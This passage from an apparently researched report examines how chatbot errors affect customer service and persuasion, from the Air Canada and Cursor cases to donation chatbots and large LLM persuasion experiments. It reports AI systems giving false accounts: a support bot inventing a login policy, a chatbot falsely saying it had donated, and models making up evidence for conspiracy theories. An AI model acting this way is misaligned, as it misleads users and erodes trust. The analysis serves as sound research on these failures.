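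None of the experiments compared repetition, contradiction and invented facts, and the researchers measured what people said they would buy, not what they bought. The results still suggest that an unsolved problem can reduce a company's sales as well as its chatbot's ratings.

### Air Canada's refund rule

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, concerns wrong advice from a chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about these fares. The chatbot said that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied in time, but the airline refused the application because its policy did not allow applications after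 travel.

The chatbot's message linked to a page with the correct rule, and Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found it there. The tribunal replied that the airline had not explained why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. A customer who checks elsewhere can also miss an error by asking about something else. Moffatt phoned the airline the same day to ask about the size of the discount, and there was no evidence that the employee mentioned the rule.

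Air Canada also argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that a company is responsible for everything on its website. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer. It awarded C$650.88 in damages, and C$812.02 in total with interest and fees. (The fares and charges itemised in the decision actually give damages of C$670.88, so two slips in addition seem to have cost Moffatt C$20.)

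Air Canada never disclosed what kind of chatbot it used in the case, which people often cite as an example of AI hallucination. An employee may have written the false answer in advance, though that would not have changed the result for Moffatt.

### Cursor's login policy

The second case did involve a generated answer. In April 2025, users of Cursor, an AI tool for programmers, found that it logged them out when they switched between devices. Goldman (2025) reports in *A customer support AI went rogue* that customers who wrote to the company received an email from "Sam" that attributed the logouts to a new login policy. Sam was a bot, and no such policy existed. The email, as quoted by eWeek, called the limit of one device per subscription "a core security feature".

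The invented policy probably did more harm than "I don't know" would have. Unexplained logouts look like a fault, and customers generally expect a company to fix its faults. The email presented the logouts as a deliberate decision to give paying customers less, so they had reason to doubt the company's goodwill as well as its competence. Goldman reports that some users cancelled their subscriptions and others complained about the lack of transparency. Michael Truell, a co-founder, wrote on Reddit that there was no such policy, apologised and said that the company was investigating a bug.

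These customers discovered the error quickly because many of them had the same problem and discussed it publicly. An error about an unusual refund can be harder to discover because the customer has nobody to compare answers with.

Goldman also quotes Melanie Warrick, co-founder of a healthcare company, who left Cursor for a different reason. She had an error that was never resolved, and support sent her the same canned response several times. "I stopped using it," she said, explaining that chasing a fix was too disruptive. Her account shows how repetition can make a customer abandon a product, although the unresolved error was at least as much to blame.

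Cursor continued to use automated support. In December 2025, *Cursor developed an internal AI help desk* (Nolan, 2025) reported Truell's statement that AI was handling 80 per cent of support tickets from the company's own employees, who can ask a colleague if it invents a policy.

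## Repetition and contradiction in persuasion

Unlike a customer who needs a refund, someone whom a chatbot asks for a donation can refuse. Repetition and contradiction might therefore make a chatbot much less persuasive, and developers tend to assume that they do. In *Alternating Recurrent Dialog Model with Large-scale Pre-trained Language Models*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2019) trained two donation chatbots that made these errors. When one user asked to hear more about the charity, a chatbot repeated its description word for word. When another user offered $1, a chatbot called this great and then asked, "so, are you going to donate anything at this time??"

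Wu and colleagues argue that such errors prevent users from trusting the chatbot and so lead to smaller donations. But they didn't measure trust or compare donations after conversations with and without errors.

### The PersuasionForGood task

Most research on this question uses the task behind the PersuasionForGood dataset, described in *Persuasion for Good* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2019). The researchers paired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online jobs for pay, and randomly picked one of each pair to be the persuader. The persuader received tips on tactics and tried to get the other worker to give part of their payment to Save the Children. The other worker knew only that the conversation would be about a charity. Afterwards, both privately entered how much they wanted to give. The worker being persuaded gave something in 54 per cent of the conversations,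 and the average gift was 35 cents.

The private amount matters because people often break promises they make in the chat. Of 236 people who agreed to donate during the conversation, 88 gave nothing and 22 gave less than they promised. Hypothetical donations are probably even less reliable. Wu and colleagues asked 14 evaluators how much they would be willing to donate after talking to ARDM, the better of their two chatbots, and the average was 81 cents. When a version of ARDM later asked Mechanical Turk workers for real money, they gave an average of 33 cents.

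It is also hard to tell from these conversations what made people give. Wang and colleagues found that only one of the ten tactics, explaining how to donate, had a significant overall link with donating. The explanation may have made giving easier, or people who had already decided to give may have asked how. The same difficulty arises with errors such as repetition, because a refusal gives the persuader a reason to repeat the request.

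### A chatbot called Jessie

In *Effects of Persuasive Dialogues*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) gave the persuader's role to a chatbot. They paid 790 Mechanical Turk workers $2 each for the task, and 45 per cent donated some of that money.

The experiment varied the chatbot's displayed name and the questions it asked before asking for money. Its messages appeared under either "Jessie" or "Jessie (bot)". It asked users personal questions (such as whether they had children), questions about charity, both, or neither. Each of the eight combinations had about 100 people.

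The name had little effect on whether people thought Jessie was human. Of those who saw "Jessie (bot)", 36 per cent thought so, compared with 34 per cent of those who saw "Jessie". The odds of donating were about 1.55 times as high among people who thought Jessie was human. At that ratio, a 40 per cent chance of donating would become 51 per cent.

People who found Jessie competent were more likely to donate. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.20 among the roughly half of participants whose belief about Jessie matched the name on the screen. Perceived competence therefore accounted for only about 4 per cent of the variation in donating (0.20²). Perceived warmth had a correlation of 0.17 with donating. Perceived competence still predicted donations among people who thought Jessie was a bot.

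These results would support the argument about errors if errors made a chatbot seem mechanical or incompetent, and if that impression made people less willing to donate. There is a little evidence for the first condition. One participant decided that Jessie was a chatbot because it "wouldn't take my answer and kept asking repeatedly". The researchers suggest that Jessie may have misread the user's answers. It sorted user messages into categories such as agreeing to donate or asking about the charity, with 84.1 per cent accuracy. If its mistakes were independent, a conversation with ten user messages would have an 82 per cent chance (1 − 0.841¹⁰) of containing at least one.

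But Jessie was also designed to ask repeatedly. It worked through a fixed list of appeals until the user agreed to give, then asked whether they would consider giving more. A user who refuses and is asked again can't tell whether the chatbot misunderstood or was designed to try again. A repeated request for a donation may be a persuasive tactic, whereas a customer service chatbot that asks twice for an order number has clearly made an error.

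The evidence for the second step is weaker. Participants rated Jessie after the conversation, so those who had already decided to give may have judged it more kindly. The researchers also didn't plant errors in some conversations and not others, so the experiment can't show whether repetition reduced donations. Finally, Jessie asked its questions from templates and took its appeals from sentences that human persuaders had written, rather than generating its own dialogue.

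One result suggests that people might forgive more in a chatbot that is labelled as a bot. Participants who saw "Jessie (bot)" rated its replies as more natural than those who saw "Jessie", although the replies were of similar quality. Shi and colleagues suggest that people expect less of a bot. This fits Crolic and colleagues' finding that a name and a face raise customers' expectations of a chatbot.

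But the evidence is weak, because naturalness was the only one of seven ratings that differed significantly. Seven independent tests have a 30 per cent chance (1 − 0.95⁷) of producing at least one such difference by luck. When the researchers kept only the people who believed the name they saw, "Jessie (bot)" got lower ratings on all seven. But that comparison isn't fair, since it sets people who took Jessie for a person, perhaps because its replies seemed natural, against people who recognised a bot.

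### How *Refine and Imitate* reduces errors

Weiyan Shi, who led the Jessie experiment, also led *Refine and Imitate*, a study aimed at reducing the errors themselves. Shi and colleagues started from ARDM and changed both its training and its method of selecting replies.

For each user message, the network generates ten candidate replies by nucleus sampling. The program then checks each candidate for repetition with the word-overlap test and for contradictions by comparing it with stored profiles. The profiles cover both speakers and together track five facts, such as whether the user has children. For instance, if the user has refused to donate, the reply "Thanks for your donation" conflicts with the user's profile. In the final system, the detectors flagged 9.0 per cent of candidates as repetitive and 6.6 per cent as inconsistent.

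During training, each candidate reply receives a reward, as does the reply the human persuader gave at that point in the dataset. In the example in the table's last column, five candidates use a persuasion tactic, three are acceptable but use no tactic, and two are faulty.

| Reply | Reward | Reward minus the average |
|---|---|---|
| The human persuader's reply | 10 | +7.5 |
| Acceptable, with a persuasion tactic | 3 | +0.5 |
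| Acceptable, without a tactic | 2 | −0.5 |
| Repetitive or inconsistent | −2 | −4.5 |

The eleven rewards in the example add up to 27, so the average is about 2.5. Shi and colleagues normalise the rewards, which usually means comparing each with the average, as in Feng and colleagues' service system. Training then makes replies with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely. In the example, it strongly discourages faulty replies and slightly discourages acceptable ones that make no attempt to persuade. Another term in the calculation keeps the network close to the original ARDM to preserve its fluency.

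In a live conversation, the network again generates ten candidates, and a filter removes any that the detectors flag. A selector then chooses among the rest. To train the selector, one expert held ten conversations with the chatbot and marked every candidate that seemed acceptable at each turn. This took three hours and produced 1,077 labelled candidates. On candidates held back for testing, the selector matched the expert's labels 79.4 per cent of the time.

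To make the chatbot more persuasive, Shi and colleagues first tried rewarding the network for candidates that the selector chose. But the selector tended to choose common sentences, so the network learned to produce them all the time, which brought back the stock replies that the project was meant to remove.

### Did fewer errors bring in more money?

The researchers had each version talk to 50 Mechanical Turk workers, who could give as much as $2 and rated the conversation from 1 to 5. The researchers also tested MISSA, an earlier chatbot with its own rules for rejecting bad replies.

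| Version | Not repetitive | Consistent | Persuasive | Overall experience | Average gift | Share who gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MISSA | – | 3.78 | – | – | $0.41 | 50% |
| ARDM | 3.17 | 3.95 | 2.33 | 3.61 | $0.33 | 50% |
| ARDM with filter | 3.25 | 3.84 | 2.73 | 3.75 | $0.38 | 57% |
| ARDM with filter and selector | 3.78 | 3.98 | 2.72 | 4.11 | $0.62 | 72% |
| Full system, with reinforcement learning | 3.50 | 4.17 | 2.98 | 4.00 | $0.53 | 61% |

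(Shares of 57 and 61 per cent aren't possible with exactly 50 people, so a few participants may be missing from those groups.)

The full system raised 20 cents more per person than ARDM, and people rated it as less repetitive and more consistent. The difference in donations was statistically significant, though only in a one-tailed test, which checks only for improvement and is easier to pass. Shi and colleagues also note that the average donation was larger than the 35 cents that human persuaders raised. That comparison is doubtful because at least some of the workers in the human conversations had much less to give. In one conversation, a pair agree to donate their full rewards of 30 cents each.

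The higher donations can't be attributed to removing errors alone, because the full system differs from ARDM in its training, filter and selector, and only the filter does nothing but remove errors. Adding just the filter raised the average donation from 33 to 38 cents, which was not a significant difference. The share of people who donated rose by 7 percentage points, but with 50 people in each group, the margin of error is about 20 points either way.

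The filter also made little difference to what users noticed. Their ratings rose by only 0.08 for avoiding repetition and fell by 0.11 for consistency. The word-overlap test misses reworded requests, which users may have minded just as much. The filter therefore removed too little of what users saw as repetition to show whether repetition is harmful.

Adding the selector had a much larger effect. The average gift rose from 38 to 62 cents, and the rating for avoiding repetition rose from 3.25 to 3.78. But the expert had picked replies that would help persuade people, so the extra money could have come from better arguments or timing as easily as from less repetition. Researchers could separate these explanations by keeping the selector and putting some repeated sentences back, but Shi and colleagues didn't test this.

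Reinforcement learning then raised the chatbot's consistency rating from 3.98 to 4.17, but the average gift fell from 62 to 53 cents. Users also found MISSA less consistent than ARDM but gave it more. Both results count against the idea that contradictions drive donors away, but neither is strong evidence, because differences of this size could easily arise by chance in such small groups. For example, the 11-point gap in the share of donors between the last two versions has a margin of error of about 18 points.

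One pattern in the figures does support the original argument. Among the four versions with a rating for repetition, the less repetitive users found a version, the more they gave. Two unrelated orderings of four versions would match exactly only one time in 24. But the ratings for overall experience follow the same order. People who enjoyed the conversation may have both given more and rated repetition more leniently, so four averages aren't enough to tell whether repetition or overall enjoyment affected how much they gave.

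### Asking again after a refusal

Another problem with the argument is that a refusal can cause repetition. In one conversation that Shi and colleagues print, the user gave ARDM the lowest possible rating for repetition and donated nothing. But the user had turned down the first request before most of the repeated ones came, and later explained that they already gave regularly to organisations that spend little on marketing. The refusal at least partly caused the repetition, because a persuader has no need to keep asking once the user has agreed to donate.

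Asking again can even persuade a user to donate. A single mother told the version with the filter and selector that she would give $0 if she had to decide right then, and that it would have to do more convincing. The chatbot made some clumsy remarks, including "It is very easy to persuade people to donate." It then asked how much she would like to give, "just to confirm", as if she had already agreed. She replied, "Well because you are so consistent, I will donate $0.50", probably meaning "persistent". By the definitions used for customer service, the chatbot had ignored her answer, but she agreed to donate and still gave it full marks for avoiding repetition.

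Another user of the same version said at the start that they had only just begun earning money. The chatbot did not pursue this and talked about children's needs instead. The user gave it 5 out of 5 for avoiding repetition, for consistency and for persuasiveness, but donated nothing. In persuasion, as in customer service, good ratings do not always come with good results.

People also disagree about how much pressure is too much. One participant found the chatbot effective because it "was not pushy", while another complained that it "didn't push hard for a donation". Averaging over both kinds of user could hide that repetition persuades some people to donate and puts others off.

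Users may also reward errors they can't detect. When a user asked the version with only the filter whether it had donated, it said it had given $1, and the user replied, "Alright well I'll do $1 too". The claim was false, like the other promises chatbots have picked up from human persuaders, but nothing in the conversation contradicted it.

### A filter for talking to scammers

The strongest result in favour of filtering comes from a different task, wasting scammers' time. Li, Qian and colleagues (2019) also trained their chatbot, MISSA, for this task in *End-to-End Trainable Non-Collaborative Dialog System*. The chatbot plays a customer, tries to keep the scammer talking and asks for the scammer's name, address and phone number. Simple rules reject unsuitable replies, such as a request for something the scammer has already provided.

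Fifteen student volunteers played the scammer. With the rules, conversations lasted an average of 14.9 turns instead of 9.9, and the students' rating of how much they wanted to continue rose from 2.87 to 3.69. The chatbot also obtained slightly more information, an average of 1.29 of the three details instead of 1.00. This suggests that avoiding needless questions helps keep someone talking even when the two sides want different things.

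However, removing the rules also raised MISSA's perplexity from 21.07 to 30.54, even though rules that only sort finished replies shouldn't affect how well the network predicts text. The two versions may therefore have differed in more than the rules. Li and colleagues also tested MISSA on the donation task, but only with automatic measures, so they don't report whether the rules affected donations.

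Developers still try to remove repetition. *The Future of Cognitive Strategy-enhanced Persuasive Dialogue Agents*, a 2024 survey, describes a donation chatbot whose training rewards persuasion, emotion, politeness, coherence and lack of repetition. *PersuaRL* (2026), a system for selling insurance, penalises words that also appeared in the chatbot's previous reply. Because the penalty covers only that one reply, it won't stop the chatbot from making the same offer every second turn.

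The alternative is to reward the outcome directly. *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* (Zeng et al., 2026) rewards the system when the other party agrees to donate and when the donation is made final, and penalises changes of mind. Training this way does not particularly discourage repetition if asking again leads to a donation.

### Answering questions

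A persuasive chatbot can also annoy people by ignoring what they say. Chen and colleagues compared two versions of their chatbot, the one that promised money it didn't have. The simpler version worked through a list of persuasion tactics regardless of what the user wrote. When one student asked who had founded Save the Children, it replied with a general description of the charity. Students complained that it didn't answer their questions, and some doubted that it considered their messages at all.

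The improved version responds to the user before it tries to persuade them. A classifier first identifies what kind of message the user has sent. If it is a factual question, the program finds the most similar question in the dataset and reuses the human persuader's answer. If it is a comment, a version of BlenderBot writes a response. The program then adds its next persuasive line, taking this response into account. When a student who already knew the charity said how important such organisations were, the chatbot agreed and mentioned children in war zones before making its emotional appeal.

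Of the 108 students, 51 talked to the simpler version and 57 to the improved one. They rated their agreement with various statements on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Statement | Simpler version | Improved version | Significant at 5 per cent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot is competent | 2.53 | 3.00 | Yes |
| The chatbot is confident | 3.35 | 3.72 | Yes |
| The chatbot is persuasive | 2.63 | 2.72 | No |
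| It increased my intention to donate | 3.00 | 3.19 | No |

Students also wrote longer messages to the improved version, averaging 5.75 words instead of 3.70, which suggests they were more engaged. They thought the chatbot was more capable too, but this had no clear effect on how persuasive they found it.

The improved version still failed on unfamiliar subjects. When one student brought up the war in Ukraine, BlenderBot couldn't produce a response that passed its safety check. The rest of the program had learned from conversations that never mentioned Ukraine, so it talked about conflicts in other countries and said it would donate. Chen and colleagues admit that this can seem dismissive.

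The experiment was too small to rule out a useful gain in persuasion. The students' answers varied so much that the true difference in the persuasiveness rating could plausibly lie anywhere between −0.3 and +0.5. The students also took part for course credit and reported only their intentions, so there were no real gifts to compare.

A rough calculation with the Jessie results shows how hard such an effect would be to detect. The improved version raised perceived competence by about half a standard deviation. If the correlation of 0.20 between competence and donating were entirely causal, that would raise the donation rate by about a tenth of a standard deviation, or some 5 percentage points. An experiment would need about 1,600 people per version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference. Chen and colleagues had fewer than 60, and *Refine and Imitate* had about 50.

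## False claims in persuasion by recent language models

Recent experiments on persuasion are much larger than the donation studies and use far more fluent models. Most concern political opinions or beliefs. In several, researchers checked the models' factual claims, so these experiments can test whether inventing facts makes a fluent model less persuasive.

### Measuring opinion change and accuracy

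The largest study is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published in *Science* in December 2025. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 language models on 76,977 adults in the UK, covering 707 political positions. Participants rated their agreement with a position on a scale from 0 to 100, exchanged two to ten rounds of messages with a model that argued for it, and rated their agreement again. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' average final ratings, in percentage points.

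To measure accuracy, the researchers used GPT-4o to pick out every checkable claim in the models' messages, 466,769 claims in all. A version of GPT-4o with web search then scored each claim from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100. Claims scoring above 50 counted as accurate, and 81 per cent did. Two professional fact-checkers also scored 198 messages, and their average scores correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.84. This agreement is close enough to compare models, though GPT-4o will have scored some individual claims wrongly.

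### More claims, more persuasion

Each model received one of eight instructions at random, such as to tell stories, appeal to the listener's moral values, or present facts and evidence. Presenting facts worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction simply to be as persuasive as possible. Across the eight instructions, each additional claim per conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. This doesn't prove that the claims caused the increase, because an instruction to present evidence may also improve the arguments in other ways.

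Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, came closer to testing this by slowing the AI down. Normally it replied almost instantly, averaged 294 words per reply, made about 37 claims per conversation, and was more persuasive than champion debaters. When it was held to a debater's speed and message length, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The researchers suggest that each claim may add a little, that more claims raise the chance that one will persuade a particular listener, or that people take a long list of arguments as a sign of a strong case. A false claim could work in any of these ways if the listener doesn't recognise it as false.

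### Why accuracy fell

In the 2025 study, several methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The table gives changes in percentage points.

| Change to the model | Persuasive effect | Share of claims that were accurate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Generating at least 12 replies and sending the one a second model predicts will persuade most | +2.3 | −2.2 |
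| Training on transcripts of persuasive conversations | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |
| Telling the model to use made-up information | −0.7 (not significant) | −2.5 |

The instruction to present facts also lowered accuracy. When given it, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, and 62 per cent of them were accurate. With other instructions it made fewer than 10, and 78 per cent were accurate. Taking 25 and 10 as round figures, false claims rose from about 2 to 9.5 per conversation, so roughly half of the 15 extra claims were false.

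A likely reason is that a model asked for more and more evidence on one issue runs out of well-known facts and uses obscure ones, which models get wrong more often. Ranking replies by how much they are expected to change someone's mind doesn't remove these errors, since a false reply scores as high as an equally convincing true one.

Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive models, instructions and training methods. Opinions moved by 15.9 points, and the models made 22.5 claims per conversation, of which 30.0 per cent were inaccurate. The averages across all conditions were 5.6 claims and 16.0 per cent. Participants therefore read about seven inaccurate claims per conversation in the most persuasive conditions, compared with about one on average.

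### Whether the false claims helped

The most persuasive models made more claims of every kind, so their success doesn't show that falsehood persuades. To separate the two, Hackenburg and colleagues compared the experimental conditions using an equation of this form:

opinion change = a + b × (all claims) + c × (inaccurate claims)

If the total number of claims stays the same, one more inaccurate claim means one fewer accurate claim. The coefficient c therefore measures how much more persuasive an inaccurate claim is than an accurate one. It was not significantly above zero in any of the study's three experiments. The instruction to use made-up information didn't increase persuasion either, but this is a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

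These results count against the idea that lies persuade better than facts. They don't show that lies work equally well, because c could also be below zero. The 2026 experiments suggest that any penalty was small. Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with listeners' sense that their partner had "lied or made things up". But the researchers didn't assign accuracy at random, so models that made more false claims may have compensated in other ways.

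The same study included real donations to Save the Children, the charity in the earlier chatbot experiments. Participants could give away any part of a £1 bonus. Talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average gift by 21 pence compared with a conversation on a neutral subject, while talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation. This part of the study didn't compare true and false appeals, so it is still unknown whether false claims would have cost the charity money.

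### Right and wrong quiz answers

Many political questions have no correct answer, so a change of opinion doesn't show that someone was misled. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) used quiz questions instead. The 888 participants each answered ten two-option questions and earned money for correct answers. Some worked alone, while others chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or with a person who earned money for persuading them. For each question, the persuader had to argue for the right or the wrong answer, chosen at random.

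| Persuader | Correct answers when arguing for the right answer | Correct answers when arguing for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Paid human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

People working alone got 70.2 per cent right. Claude raised this by 12 percentage points when it argued for the truth and lowered it by 15 when it argued for a falsehood, but there was less room for improvement than for harm, because only about 30 per cent of answers would have been wrong without help. Claude's arguments for the truth removed 41 per cent of the possible errors (12.2/29.8), while its arguments for falsehoods turned 22 per cent of the answers that would have been right into wrong ones (15.1/70.2). For human persuaders, the figures were 26 and 11 per cent. By this measure, arguments for the truth were clearly more effective, perhaps because people who know an answer are hard to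 talk out of it.

Claude also lost influence as the quiz went on. On the first question, people followed it about 13 points more often than human persuaders, but this lead shrank by about one point per question. The decline came mainly from wrong answers, for which agreement fell by 1.6 points per question, or about 14 points over the quiz. The decline for right answers was not significant. Human persuaders' influence stayed the same.

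In an exploratory analysis, Liu and colleagues found that after quiz takers saw through a false argument, meaning that they stayed at least 80 per cent confident in the right answer, their agreement with Claude fell from 72.6 to 60.5 per cent, whereas agreement with human persuaders hardly changed. People who see through an argument may be harder to persuade anyway, but that should have lowered agreement with human persuaders too. The result suggests that a false claim can reduce an AI's influence once people recognise that it is false.

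Repetition may have contributed to the decline. When the researchers asked a newer language model to count repetitive sentence patterns and rhetorical devices, it found an average of 5.3 for Claude and 3.1 for the human persuaders. People may start to resist once they recognise a tactic. But repetition alone doesn't easily explain the decline, since it should also have weakened Claude's arguments for right answers.

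### Telling a model to be truthful

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) directly changed a model's truthfulness in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and discussed it with a model that argued either for or against it. They rated their belief in the theory from 0 to 100 before and after the discussion. The first three experiments used different versions of GPT-4o. In the table, "false" means that an automated fact-checker gave a score below 40 out of 100.

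| Version of GPT-4o | Belief after arguments for the theory | False claims | Belief after arguments against it | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | 26.5% | −12.1 | 11.8% |
| Standard | +11.9 | 22.8% | −12.9 | 4.5% |
| Standard, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | 5.9% | −11.0 | 4.0% |

In the first two experiments, the model was about as persuasive when arguing for the theories as when arguing against them, although it made many more false claims when arguing for them. These false claims did not reduce trust. In the first experiment, trust in generative AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale after arguments for a theory and by 0.37 after arguments against one. Participants also thought the arguments for the theories were stronger. They may have judged the model more favorably when it supported something they already half believed.

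Instructing the model to be accurate cut the effect of arguing for a theory by roughly two thirds, partly because the model did not always argue for it. In 15 per cent of conversations with this instruction, the model failed to argue for the theory, often arguing against it, and belief fell by an average of 14 points. When it did argue for the theory, its effect was 64 per cent of the standard model's.

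The missing third is some of the best evidence that false claims can add to persuasion, though the model may also have argued less forcefully. This result needn't conflict with the political experiments, because true evidence is easy to find for most political positions but scarce for a false conspiracy theory, so a persuader has more need to invent claims when arguing for the theory. The model could still mislead people without false statements by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out their context.

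In their fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues allowed newer models to invent evidence. When arguing for the theories, Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23 points with 41 per cent of its claims false, Grok 4 by 21 points with 82 per cent false, and Gemini 3 Pro by 16 points with 89 per cent false. The models that made a higher share of false claims were not more persuasive, though the models also differ in many other ways. GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory despite its instructions, and belief fell by 14 points.

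People were more cautious about repeating the claims in public. Participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and said how likely they were to share it. None of the four models significantly increased the share of people willing to post in favour of a theory, while arguments against the theories reduced that share by 24 points. False claims may therefore be less useful to a campaign that wants people to spread its message, even if they change people's private beliefs.

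### Correcting false claims afterwards

After the model had argued for a theory, the researchers told participants that it had misled them, and a second copy of the model rebutted the false claims. In the first experiment, belief in the theory then fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the arguments.

The correction therefore more than reversed the change, but it may not have removed all of the harm. People who had heard only arguments against their theory ended 12.1 points below their starting level, about twice as far below as people who received the correction. The comparison isn't exact, because the correction addressed particular false claims and not the whole theory. The correction also came immediately and included an admission of deception. A persuader who profits from a false claim has little reason to correct it promptly or admit the deception, and a listener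 who hears the truth weeks later might not connect it with the conversation.

### Warning people beforehand

Warnings can make people less easily persuaded by AI even if nobody identifies the specific errors. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, showed some participants a short notice before a political conversation with an AI, warning that language models can make mistakes, present information selectively, and follow instructions to persuade or manipulate. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the notice cut opinion change by 48 per cent. It didn't significantly reduce trust in generative AI in general. Also telling participants which side the model would argue for made no significant difference.

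*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested which information about a chatbot affects how much it persuades people. In the experiment, 1,500 UK adults talked to a chatbot working for a campaign. Opinions moved by 12.6 points with no notice and by 13.1 with a prominent label saying the content was AI-generated. At least 98 per cent of people in every group knew they were talking to an AI, so the label added almost nothing to what they knew. When the notice also revealed the chatbot's instructions, including to persuade them and hide this aim, opinions moved by only 6.3 points.

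The chatbot was the same in every group and had no information about which notice people had seen. The notice didn't identify any false claim, so the drop came from people knowing the chatbot's purpose. People who saw the instructions also found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties for it.

This kind of suspicion could weaken true arguments as much as false ones. For example, a public health campaign that stated its purpose might lose influence even if all its claims were accurate. Neither study tested whether a warning helps people tell true arguments from false ones.

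## Whether users tolerate errors more in customer service than in persuasion

People who know that a chatbot is trying to persuade them are harder to persuade, and they might also be less forgiving of its mistakes. There is little evidence for the common and plausible claim that people must have a smooth conversation to be persuaded, whereas customers put up with errors to get what they need. One paper on donation chatbots states the opposite.

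### Where the claim comes from

*Refine and Imitate* (Shi and colleagues) says in its introduction that persuasion needs a highly smooth conversation, and cites the 2020 donation experiment with the chatbot Jessie. That experiment had no customer-service group and planted no errors in its conversations, so it can't show that people tolerate fewer errors in persuasion than in customer service.

Shi and colleagues do start from a similar assumption in their introduction, but their experiment did not test it. They argue that users' opinion of a chatbot matters more when it sells products or tries to change behaviour than when it is a simple assistant, because people have to work out the intent behind a persuasive chatbot's messages and weigh those messages against their own views.

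Its results also provide little evidence that smoother dialogue is linked to donating. Among participants whose belief about Jessie matched the name on the screen, donating had a correlation of only 0.13 with ratings of how natural the replies were and 0.03 with ratings of engagement. Neither correlation was statistically significant.

The experiment could measure refusals to donate, but it was also a poor test of whether errors make people leave a conversation early. Participants received their $2 only after finishing the task, and they could leave the conversation only after ten turns or when Jessie ended it. The researchers also removed careless or uncooperative participants, such as those who had typed fewer than 50 words. Someone who would have left a real donation chat after the second repeated question would either have stayed for the money or been excluded from the data.

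No study found for this report supports the other half of the claim, that users tolerate errors in customer service. Shi and colleagues expected the improvements in *Refine and Imitate* to help ordinary task-oriented systems too.

### A paper that says the opposite

In the paper that introduced the donation chatbot ARDM, Wu and colleagues argue that errors reduce trust and donations. They also report "a higher tolerance for errors in the persuasion setting" than in customer service. Two of the four authors, Yu Li and Zhou Yu, also worked on *Refine and Imitate*, so closely related teams published opposing views about a year apart.

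The evidence for this version of the claim is no better. Wu and colleagues had 14 people talk to the donation chatbots, but no customers talked to the service system. A program scored its replies against existing conversations about restaurants, hotels and other travel services, so the scores don't measure how users react to errors.

The scoring was also a rough guide to what would annoy a customer, because it gave zero both to questions a customer would probably welcome and to ones they would probably resent. Wu and colleagues examined 30 replies that had scored zero and judged that 19 were not really mistakes. In one of these, a user asked about a restaurant and the system sensibly asked what kind of food they wanted, but the reply scored zero because the one in the original conversation had given an address. Another six of the 30 asked for information the user had already provided.

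The search also found no experiment that directly compares tolerance in the two settings, though one may exist. Such an experiment would need to plant the same errors in both kinds of conversation, assign people to conversations at random, and include an error-free version of each kind.

Even then, the answer could depend on how the researchers defined tolerance. Suppose errors reduced the share of customers who finished their request from 80 to 70 per cent, and the share of people who donated from 40 to 30 per cent. Both shares fell by 10 percentage points, which suggests equal tolerance. But the errors eliminated one in eight completed requests and one in four donations, which suggests that people are less tolerant in persuasion.

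### Why errors might do more harm in persuasion

The simplest argument that users tolerate errors more in customer service is that customers need the conversation to succeed, so they have a reason to help fix errors, for example by correcting a date. Li and colleagues call persuasion a non-collaborative task, meaning that the user and the system do not share a goal. For example, a user who is asked to donate but never wanted to can refuse.

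People may also interpret the same error less charitably when they suspect a persuasive motive. *The Persuasion Knowledge Model* (Friestad and Wright, 1994) describes how people learn about persuaders' goals and tactics and use that knowledge to cope with attempts to influence them. For example, a shopper who has learned that "only two left" is a sales tactic may ignore it. *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research* (Isaac and Calder, 2025), a review, describes this knowledge as a kind of literacy in common marketing tactics, together with assumptions about what marketers hope to achieve with them.

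A person with this knowledge might see an error as a tactic. A wrong number from a library's chatbot looks like a slip, but if a charity's chatbot overstates how many children a donation will feed, the error may look like deliberate exaggeration. A repeated question can also look like pressure.

Research on advertising confirms that people respond differently when they are aware of a motive. Eisend, van Reijmersdal and colleagues combined the results of 61 papers on notices that content is sponsored. The notices increased people's persuasion knowledge and resistance, and made the content seem less credible. *Persuasion Knowledge in the Marketplace* (2021), also a meta-analysis, reports that persuasion knowledge usually leads to less favourable opinions of what marketers do, though the findings vary considerably. Thinking about a persuader's motives can even increase credibility if people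 find the persuader's tactic credible.

The Jessie experiment hints that suspicion also matters with chatbots. People who saw the name "Jessie" without the "(bot)" label but suspected a bot were the least likely to donate. They may have felt deceived, but people who tend to suspect a bot may also be less willing to give.

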